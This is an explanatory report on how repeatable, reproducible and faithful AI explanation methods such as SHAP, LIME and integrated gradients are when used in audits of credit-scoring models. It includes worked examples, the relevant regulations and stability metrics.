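# Reproducibility and stability of explanation methods used in AI audits

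## What an audit asks of an explanation, and how explanations are computed

An explanation method is a procedure applied to a trained AI model to find out what drove its output. Most methods return attributions, which are numbers showing how much input features, such as income or loan length, or internal parts of the model contributed to the result. Researchers also call this post-hoc explanation because the model already exists when the method runs. Lenders use these methods to give refused applicants reasons, and auditors use them to examine systems whose workings nobody can work out by direct inspection. In this report, an audit is an examination of an AI system against a stated question or standard by someone answerable for the finding.

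Many explanation methods contain random steps, so a second run can give a different answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-risk model that refuses a loan, with high confidence, to an applicant called Alice. The model is a neural network trained on a 16-feature version of German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications. One run of the explanation software ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run of the same software, on the same model and application, ranks her savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Alice might ask for a shorter loan after reading the first list or start saving after reading the second, and she has no way to tell which advice is better.

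### Who audits, and what they want to know

In a bank, validators test a model before use and monitor it afterwards. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, internal auditors judge whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, generally without repeating that work. Outside auditors, such as consultancies and academic teams, examine a system under contract or on their own initiative. Regulators use legal powers to examine systems, and AI laboratories audit their own language models before and after release.

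Different auditors ask different questions. A regulator handling Alice's complaint wants the reasons for one decision and so needs a local explanation, which concerns a single input. An auditor who suspects discrimination wants to know whether a model relies on a protected trait such as sex or race. One applicant's case is not enough to show this, so the auditor usually relies on a global explanation, which combines attributions over many decisions. A low attribution for sex does not rule out discrimination, because occupation or shopping history may carry much of the same information. Auditors at an AI laboratory may be looking for hidden behaviour, which a language model shows only in circumstances that ordinary testing has missed. They often examine the model's internal activity instead of its inputs.

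An auditor can tolerate more variation between reruns for some questions than for others. The reasons given for refusing one applicant depend on how a few features rank for that person, and small shifts can change the ranking. Averaging over thousands of applicants removes much of the noise, provided the errors are independent. If the software uses the same random sample of comparison data for every applicant, they all share part of the error, and averaging does not remove that part.

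### SHAP, LIME and gradient attribution

SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP the players are the features and the proceeds are the model's output. The method asks how much the output changes when a feature joins a group of features that are already present, and averages that change over all possible groups. A model cannot usually run with half its inputs missing, so the software fills each absent feature with values from background data, a set of rows drawn from, for example, the training set. For an applicant x and a group S of present features, the value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others take theirs from the background rows. With d features in all, the Shapley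 value of feature m is

$$\phi_m=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is feature m's marginal contribution to the group S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before m when the features join in random order.

Suppose a model uses two features, A and B, to predict the probability of default, with v(none) = 0.2, v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 0.3 and v(both) = 0.8. Feature A adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 when it joins first and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 when it joins after B, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. Feature B adds 0.1 when it joins first and 0.3 when it joins after A, so its attribution is 0.2. A is the main reason for the refusal because its attribution is larger.

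The analyst runs the software again, and the software draws another background sample. v(A) is an average over the background rows' values of B, and v(B) is an average over their values of A, so both can change. Suppose v(A) falls to 0.35 and v(B) rises to 0.45. A then gets half the sum of 0.15 and 0.35, which is 0.25, and B gets half the sum of 0.25 and 0.45, which is 0.35.

| Background sample | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
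|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second run | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The order of the two attributions has reversed. The prediction is 0.8 in both runs, because v(both) uses only the applicant's own values and no background rows. In practice v(none), the average output over the background, would also change slightly, but this would not affect the ranking, because with two features the gap between the attributions is exactly v(A) − v(B). The usual arithmetic check would not detect the reversal, because it only tests whether the Shapley values sum to v(both) − v(none), which is 0.6 in each run, and they do.

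For real models, software samples the groups too, which adds a second source of error. The formula needs 2^(d−1) groups for each feature, so an exact calculation for the 16 features of German Credit would cover 65,536 groups. With 100 background rows, that is more than 6.5 million model evaluations for one applicant. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials, and capped Kernel SHAP, a widely used version, at 1,024 groups. They also point out that the background is part of what the attribution means. Comparing Alice with all past applicants targets a different quantity from comparing her with approved applicants, so extra runs will not make the two answers agree.

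LIME approximates a complex model with a simple one near a single input. It makes many randomly altered copies of that input, obtains the model's output for each and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, typically a linear one with few terms, and reports its coefficients as the explanation. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues applied LIME to a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on German Credit data. For one loan that the forest rated 82% likely to be bad, LIME gave a low checking account balance and a low age as the main drivers. These attributions describe the model's behaviour, not the applicant's real creditworthiness, and the forest was right about 74% of the time. LIME's result depends on the random copies, how many there are and how quickly the weights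 fall off with distance. A wide neighbourhood can average over regions where the model behaves quite differently, and a narrow one leaves few data points with enough weight to affect the fit.

Gradient attribution uses calculus instead of sampling. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and for a neural network the method used to compute gradients in training also computes it for every input at once. Because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, it can miss an input's overall contribution. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income rises from zero to €50,000, then stays flat. For an applicant who earns €80,000, the gradient is zero, although income accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients, a common variant, addresses this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a chosen baseline input to the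 applicant's input, then multiplying by the difference between the two. The applicant's income receives an attribution of 1 with a baseline of zero income but 0 with a baseline of €60,000, so the choice of baseline affects the result, as the choice of background data does in SHAP. With a fixed model and baseline, the calculation involves no random draws, except in versions that deliberately add noise, so reruns agree up to rounding. It requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have, whereas SHAP and LIME in their general forms only require someone to submit inputs and record outputs.

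### Five properties that an auditor has to keep apart

Repeatability is agreement between runs that use the same model, input and settings and differ only in their random draws. Alice's two lists are not repeatable in this sense, whereas the design of integrated gradients with a fixed baseline almost guarantees repeatability.

Reproducibility means that explanations still agree when something larger changes: the data sample, the software, the team, or the seed used in training. A seed is the number that initializes a random number generator and so determines the random choices in a run. A lender might retrain its model on the same data with a new seed, refuse the same applicants as before, and find that some refusal notices now give different reasons, which repeating the explanations on the old model would not have revealed.

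Stability is how little an explanation changes under a particular kind of variation, and a claim of stability means little unless it specifies that variation. For example, an auditor could raise the amount Alice asked for by one euro, keep every random draw fixed, and check whether the leading features stay the same. An explanation that passes this test can still change completely when the draws change.

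Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. A lender that printed "credit history" on every refusal would give perfectly repeatable explanations with no faithfulness. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a case of doubtful faithfulness. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that heard the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the profiling behind the refusal.

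Robustness to gaming is how hard it is to get a favourable audit result without having the property the audit is meant to verify. Suppose a lender runs SHAP twenty times and files the one run in which the applicant's postcode falls outside the top four features. Every number in the filing is genuine, and an auditor who reran that file with the recorded seed would get the same list. Because the audited party may gain from such a choice, some people think audits need robustness to gaming more than reproducibility.

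### The rules that create the demand

Much of the demand for explanations comes from law and banking supervision. None of the main laws or supervisory texts requires explanations to be stable, whether by setting a number of runs or by limiting how much the runs may disagree. Several do require accuracy, which is closer to faithfulness than to stability.

The oldest of these duties is the US adverse-action notice. A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, in most cases within 30 days, and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the statement of reasons to be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender may not cite only its internal standards or a failing score. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons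 must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, though the bureau considers a list of more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

Under this rule, a lender would have difficulty writing Alice's notice. A notice based on the first run would wrongly omit savings status if it was a principal reason for her refusal, and a notice based on the second would wrongly include it if it was not. The lender cannot tell from one run which error it is making.

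The bureau does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons for a refusal in a scoring system. The lender can compare the refused applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then pick the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she scores 10 points on income and 10 on length of residence. All applicants average 18 and 15, while those who barely passed average 13 and 16. Her main shortfall is income when she is compared with all applicants (8 points to 5), but residence when she is compared with those who barely passed (6 points to 3). The bureau accepts either answer. It also accepts any other method that produces "substantially similar" results, but does not say how to measure similarity. This is the closest the rule comes to an agreement test, and it covers only agreement between different methods,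 not between repeated runs of the same method.

The CFPB expressly applied this rule to AI in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau took the position that a lender cannot excuse missing reasons by claiming its technology is too opaque to understand. The bureau withdrew this circular and a 2023 successor on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the rule itself remains in force. In April 2026 the bureau also decided to stop using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July 2026. In audits under that statute, evidence that a model used a protected trait itself now carries more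 weight than a difference in approval rates.

Two articles of the EU AI Act bear directly on explanations. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret and use the output properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Neither article specifies an explanation method or a test of whether explanations agree. Damen and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Protiviti, argue that these duties implicitly call for explanation methods when a model is too complex for its output to be justified from the model alone, but they concede that some of these methods give inconsistent interpretations.

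An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month in The National Law Review, reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The postponed duties include Article 13. Article 86 is in another chapter, on market surveillance, but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is less clear when it will apply in practice.

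The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU Court of Justice read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

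The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which measures something different from a Shapley value. In the two-feature example, A's attribution of 0.4 does not show how much A would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. A company that provides SHAP values has therefore not necessarily given the kind of answer the court described. The words "actually applied" do amount to a requirement of faithfulness, and the company had to explain how its actual profiling differed from what it had described to the customer.

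Banks in the United States also work under supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on faulty or misused models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced guidance that dated from 2011. The new version is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It is not enforceable, and failure to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. For models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They do not define those measures or ask anyone to repeat them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators,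 also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank's own validators decide how many times to run an explanation and how much disagreement to accept.

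## Fixing the question and the settings before the first run

An auditor who runs the software before deciding what claim to test may let the output influence that decision. Suppose a consultant runs SHAP a hundred times on one refusal, finds income ranked first every time, and reports that the lending system relies on income. The runs support only the much narrower claim that income was the main factor in this refusal by this model. The consultant hasn't tested other applicants or the model the lender will train next year. Writing the claim down first guards against overgeneralizing because the claim determines what the auditor has to repeat.

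| Claim | What the auditor repeats | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Why this model decided this case | The explanation, with new random draws | Model, input and settings |
| What this model relies on overall | The explanation over many cases, and the draw of the cases themselves | Model and settings |
| What this training procedure tends to produce | The training, with new seeds and, if the claim extends that far, new data samples; then the explanation of each resulting model | Procedure, cases explained and explanation settings |
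| Which internal mechanism causes a behaviour | The search for the mechanism, and the experiment of disabling or altering it, on fresh inputs | Model and definition of the behaviour |

Evidence for one row does not carry over to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets. Even when two models made identical predictions, their explanations credited different features in more than a third of cases. An auditor of a training procedure also has to be careful with averages, because the average explanation across runs may not describe any of the models produced. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats the explanations from repeated runs of one training pipeline as a population and checks whether any single model supports the average explanation.

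*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposed separate indices for stability under input noise, redundant features, retraining and shifts in the data, and an option to merge them into one score. The separate indices are more useful for an audit, because a method could get a respectable merged score by being stable under input noise even if its explanations changed completely under retraining.

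### Target quantity and estimate

The claim also determines many of the software's settings. The target quantity is the value the software would return with unlimited computing time, and the estimate is what one run returns. Some settings, such as the seed, only scatter the estimate around the target, so averaging over more runs reduces the scatter. Other settings change the target, and therefore the question being answered. More runs then only make the answer to that question more precise.

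Drawing another 100 background rows from the same group of applicants adds noise, while switching to a different group changes the target. The two comparisons that the CFPB allows illustrate a change of target. In a scorecard that adds up points, the exact Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points minus the average points in the background, so the shortfalls that a lender computes under either comparison are Shapley values with the sign reversed. Switching the comparison group changed the applicant's main reason from income to length of residence, even though the calculation involved no random sampling.

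Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recall a view from the philosophy of science that an explanation succeeds only relative to a set of alternatives. The background data supply that set. For example, they determine whether the analyst is explaining why a loan applicant scored worse than applicants in general or worse than the people who got loans. Compressing the background data into a few cluster averages makes the output steadier, but Hwang and colleagues point out that it also changes the comparison.

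### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP software can fill in absent features in two ways. Marginal Shapley values take the missing values from background rows regardless of the features already present. Conditional Shapley values take them only from the range that is plausible given those features. In symbols, with X a random row of data and the bar marking the absent features,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

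Marginal and conditional values agree when the features are independent, but applicants' features seldom are. Suppose a model's risk score is the applicant's debt, measured in standard deviations from the average. The data also include her number of credit cards, which the model doesn't use but which has a correlation of 0.8 with debt. She is one standard deviation above average on both. Her marginal values are 1 for debt and 0 for cards. To calculate the conditional values, assume both features follow a normal distribution. Knowing only her number of cards then raises her expected debt to 0.8, so cards add 0.8 when they are included first and nothing when they are included after debt. Averaging the two gives cards a value of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for debt, so 40% of the credit goes to a feature the model doesn't use.

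Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index, but conditional values still credited body mass index. They called marginal values true to the model and conditional values true to the data, and argued that the choice depends on the application.

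Two experiments supported them. In the first, they predicted loan defaults with a logistic regression and reset each applicant's features to the average, one by one, in order of importance. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. That result was nearly guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal value equals the change in log odds from resetting it, so the experiment mostly illustrates the definition rather than testing it. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

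Others think one side is right. Rozenfeld (2024), writing at the bank Capital One, argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the conditional approach is unsound on causal grounds and that analysts should prefer marginal values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, objects that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, partly because calculating them involves querying the model on implausible combinations of features. For example, the model's output for a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment has little practical meaning.

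In an audit, the choice between marginal and conditional values usually depends on the written claim they have to support. A refusal notice has to describe the factors the lender actually considered. Marginal values fit it better because they give exactly zero to any feature outside the model. Conditional values can help in a search for proxies. If sex is not an input but receives a large conditional value, other inputs carry information about sex, though Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can reveal this too. The large value does not prove that the model uses sex.

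### The baseline and the kernel width

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline for integrated gradients to what it means for a feature to be missing. A feature that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so if the baseline is zero missed payments, a clean payment record can never appear among the reasons for an approval.

Analysts sometimes average over many baselines drawn from the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this reduces the dependence on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the population to draw from. Analysts also cannot settle the choice with a performance score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how well attributions rank pixels by their effect on the model. On 500 images, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline and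 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. But such tests replace pixels with a baseline of their own, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that which method scores best depends heavily on that baseline.

LIME's equivalent is the kernel width, ν, which sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. For tabular data, LIME divides each numeric feature into ranges, four by default. A copy that falls outside the applicant's range on m features gets the weight exp(−m/2ν²). The default width for d features is √(0.75d). With 16 features, the average copy is outside the applicant's range on 12 of them and gets a weight of 0.61, so the default explanation is not very local. At ν = 1, the same copy would get a weight of 0.0025.

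*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) contains a proof that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and a formula for those values in which ν appears. The formula allows even the sign to depend on the width. Take a model with two features, income and loan length. Being in the applicant's income range raises the predicted risk by 0.2 if the loan length is also in her range, and lowers it by 0.2 if it is not. With unlimited copies, LIME's coefficient for income is

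$$0.2\,q-0.2\,(1-q),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

where q is the weighted share of copies that keep her loan-length range. At ν = 0.5 the coefficient is +0.08, and at the default width of 1.22 it is −0.07. In between, at about 0.67, it is zero and income drops out of the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns of exactly that accident. Five million copies would only confirm each answer to more decimal places.

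*OptiLIME* (2020) reports that wider kernels make LIME more repeatable but also make its simple model fit the complex one less well. Choosing the width that gives the steadiest output can therefore worsen the fit.

### When methods disagree about one decision

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely used more than one method, and 21 had often met disagreement. They judged disagreement by comparing the top features, the order of those features and the direction of their effects. Hardly anyone compared the raw numbers, since 24 of the 25 considered them incomparable across methods.

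The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same direction, and signed rank agreement only those that match on both. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of a chosen set of features. If one method ranks savings, duration and amount highest, in that order, and another ranks savings, amount and age highest, feature agreement is 2/3 but rank agreement is 1/3.

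They then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on criminal-justice, credit, news and image data. They ran the sampling methods until extra samples barely changed the output, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random draws explain little of what they found:

- On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
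- On the news classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.
- On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on 95% of the top segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

In another study, 25 participants looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They cited a method's theory or publication date in 33% of cases, a better match with their intuition in 32%, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in 23%. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure of fidelity.

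These habits are risky in an audit. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input (the gradient multiplied by the feature's value) credited only age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Across all disagreements, participants chose that method 7% of the time and Kernel SHAP 67%. An auditor who follows the popular choice might never investigate that kind of lead.

Later work found that a single method can produce conflicting explanations when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the settings of perturbation methods alter the explanations of a model that detects floods in radar images. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the right settings differ from model to model, so an auditor cannot safely copy them from the last audit. *Reckoning with the Disagreement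 Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that its explanations agree. Developers may find this convenient, but the resulting agreement is no longer independent evidence about the model.

### Do the methods answer different questions?

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that most reported disagreement should be expected because the methods compute different quantities. Some of Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. In a linear model with weight β on a feature, the gradient gives the slope, β, for every applicant, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the feature's contribution, β times the applicant's value.

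*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) offers a more demanding test. If methods differ only in how they treat interactions and dependent features, they should agree wherever neither is present. One example in the paper contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. A method that averages over X₂ gives X₁ an effect of zero, while one that uses the known value of X₂ gives 3x₁x₂. Both are correct, and the two methods agree among cases where X₂ = 1.

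The researchers wrote an algorithm that searches for such regions and applied it to records of hourly bicycle rentals. After three levels of splitting, disagreement on held-out records fell to between 2% and 16% of its original level, across three types of model and four pairs of methods. This is good evidence for the reply, but it comes from one dataset, and the comparison left out LIME and gradient methods. Another cause of disagreement could still apply there. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is hard to approximate, so each method may be wrong in its own way.

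An auditor can separate the two causes of disagreement between methods with a check that Sarpong and Commey propose. The auditor confirms that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and measures each method's approximation error against a much larger run. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these steps. Agreement may also be spurious. Schuster and Boge accept it as support only if the methods share a goal and also give different explanations for clearly different cases.

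### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

Preregistering a study means filing a dated plan before seeing the results. Psychologists began doing this after they found that undisclosed choices in the analysis could make almost any result look significant. For an audit of explanations, the plan would contain the claim, the finding that would count against it, and every setting that changes what the explanation measures. Half of Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist can serve as a template: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, the baseline or background, the treatment of absent features, and the path or sampling design. A dated plan makes it harder to switch later to settings that favor the audited party.

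Some evidence suggests that a written specification narrows the range of results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents that independently analysed the same data reached scattered conclusions, and the researchers could steer those conclusions. When the researchers gave agents the documented specification of one human team from an earlier study of soccer data, and allowed deviations where the agents saw good reason, the estimates clustered around the human team's result. The test covered only one specification, so it is encouraging but limited evidence.

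Preregistration does not show whether another reasonable plan would have led to a different conclusion. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the choices in an analysis to a decision tree in which each branch ends in a result and a preregistered plan follows only one branch. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists every decision, keeps the options that someone could reasonably defend, runs every combination and reports the spread of results. A specification curve plots these results in order of size and marks below each one the settings that produced it. The number of combinations grows quickly, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed 960 to cover the decisions in one social science study.

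Suppose an auditor wants to know whether postcode was a main reason for refusing an applicant. Three defensible backgrounds, two methods (marginal and conditional SHAP) and two list lengths (k = 3 and k = 5) give twelve results. The auditor needs to compute only six explanations, because both list lengths come from the same ranking.

| Background | Marginal: rank of postcode | In top 3? | In top 5? | Conditional: rank of postcode | In top 3? | In top 5? |
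|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 | No | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Approved applicants | 5 | No | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 8 | No | No | 6 | No | No |

Postcode makes the list in six of the twelve results, but never when the comparison is with people who barely passed, perhaps because they live in similar areas. Conditional SHAP ranks postcode higher than marginal SHAP does throughout, so some of its credit probably belongs to features that vary with postcode. These patterns are more informative than the fraction of results that list postcode. That fraction is not the probability that postcode mattered, because the combinations are not random draws and adding a fourth background would change it.

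Someone free to choose a single cell could accurately report either that postcode was the second most important reason or that it was not in the top five. The written claim removes much of that freedom. If the auditor has to say which factors the model itself used, the conditional columns no longer apply. Six results remain, and the two positive ones appear only when the list has five reasons. The auditor can preregister one of the six as the main result and publish the other five beside it.

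## Repeating the explanation on an unchanged model

With the claim and the settings written down, the auditor can rerun the explanation and measure how much the result changes. The model, input and settings stay the same, so any difference comes from random draws inside the explanation software. This check takes little compute because it requires no retraining, but it is easy to get wrong. A fixed seed or an insensitive measure can make an unstable explanation look stable.

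### Where the random draws happen

LIME draws a new set of altered copies each time it runs. Before fitting the simple model, the software selects a few features, usually with lasso regression, which sets weak coefficients to zero (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*). Only the copies are random, but the selection step can magnify small differences between one set and the next. If savings and loan length fit the outputs almost equally well, LIME may keep savings and drop loan length with one set of copies, then do the reverse with the next.

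Sampled SHAP randomly draws both the background rows and the groups of present features. The basic version, Shapley Sampling, draws separate groups for each feature, as Goldwasser and Hooker explain in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024). Kernel SHAP uses one collection of groups to compute all the attributions in a single regression. This is more efficient, but it can make the errors in different attributions depend on one another.

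Some methods involve no random draws once the model and settings are fixed. They include the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image model. SHAP also involves none if the software evaluates every group of features and always uses the same background. Ten features form only 1,024 groups, few enough to evaluate in a typical run. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes the values without sampling groups, so only the background can vary.

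Fixing the seed makes random methods return the same output every time too. This lets an auditor check that a filed explanation came from the stated run, but it doesn't show what other draws would have produced. To measure repeatability, the auditor has to change the seed and confirm that the change reaches every random step. That can be hard even with standard software. Hwang and colleagues report that when the software samples groups, Kernel SHAP's seed setting does not control which ones it draws.

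### Measures of agreement

The auditor then needs a number for how far two runs differ. Euclidean distance compares the attributions themselves. For two runs with attributions φ and φ′,

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_m\left(\phi_m-\phi'_m\right)^2}$$

Top-k Jaccard distance ignores the sizes and compares the two lists of the k most important features, T and T′:

$$J_k=1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}$$

The Jaccard distance between the lists from two runs is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For lists of three features, the only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the lists share two features, they contain four different features in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If they share one, they contain five, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

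Jaccard distance takes no account of order within the list. Rank-biased overlap does, and gives more weight to the top. At each depth ℓ it calculates A(ℓ), the share of the first ℓ places that the two rankings have in common, and then averages these shares with weights that shrink as the depth grows. Hwang and colleagues use the version

$$S=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A(\ell)+p^{d},\qquad p=1-\frac1d$$

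for d features, and report 1 − S so that higher numbers mean more disagreement.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In the first row below, four features have almost equal attributions and their order reverses between runs. In the second row, the attributions change more but the order stays the same.

| First run | Second run | Euclidean distance | Top-2 Jaccard distance | 1 − rank-biased overlap |
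|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30) | 0.045 | 1 | 0.48 |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.09) | (0.50, 0.35, 0.18, 0.11) | 0.117 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair has the smaller Euclidean distance, but its top-two lists share no features. If a lender printed two reasons on a refusal notice after each run, neither reason would appear on both notices. The pair's score of 0.48 is the highest that this version of rank-biased overlap can produce with four features, because any two rankings of four must share features by the third place. An auditor who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would mistake a total reversal for moderate disagreement.

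The list-based measures are more relevant for a refusal notice, since the applicant sees the list and not the numbers. But a high Jaccard distance can occur even when the software works correctly. In the first row, both runs support the conclusion that the four features matter about equally, so the mistake would be to report two of them as the main reasons.

Visani and colleagues designed two indices for LIME, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares every pair of calls and averages the share of selected features that the two have in common. If three calls select income, savings and age; income, savings and loan length; and income, age and loan length, every pair shares two features out of three and the VSI is 67. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the features' coefficients. For each feature, it takes the calls that selected it, computes a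 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in each call, and finds the share of interval pairs that overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

Very noisy coefficients can still have a CSI close to 100, because two correct 95% intervals of equal width for the same coefficient overlap about 99.4% of the time, however wide they are. A low CSI is more informative than a high one, because it means the coefficients differ between calls by more than their stated error.

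The researchers, several of whom worked at the credit-information company CRIF, tried the indices on a model trained on Italian loan data. They ran LIME ten times on one reliable payer, keeping seven features. With well-chosen settings, his credit bureau score and his lack of missed instalments ranked as most important in every run. With a poor choice of kernel width and of the penalty in the linear fit, the explanation changed from run to run. Computing both indices took less than 12 seconds on a laptop. *OptiLIME* uses the same indices in a tuning rule to find the most stable setting that still keeps an acceptable fit to the model.

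### Five runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of SHAP's repeatability so far. They used separate seeds for training the model and computing the explanation. By changing one seed at a time, they measured the explanation's randomness on a fixed model separately from the effect of retraining. Each measurement used five runs, which gave ten pairs to compare for every test case. SHAP's background data had 100 rows. The experiment covered two versions of SHAP and five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

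The table gives their results for the FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn backgrounds. Each percentage is a share of all comparisons between two runs on the same case.

| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Top-3 distance above the reference | Leading feature differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not given |
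| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

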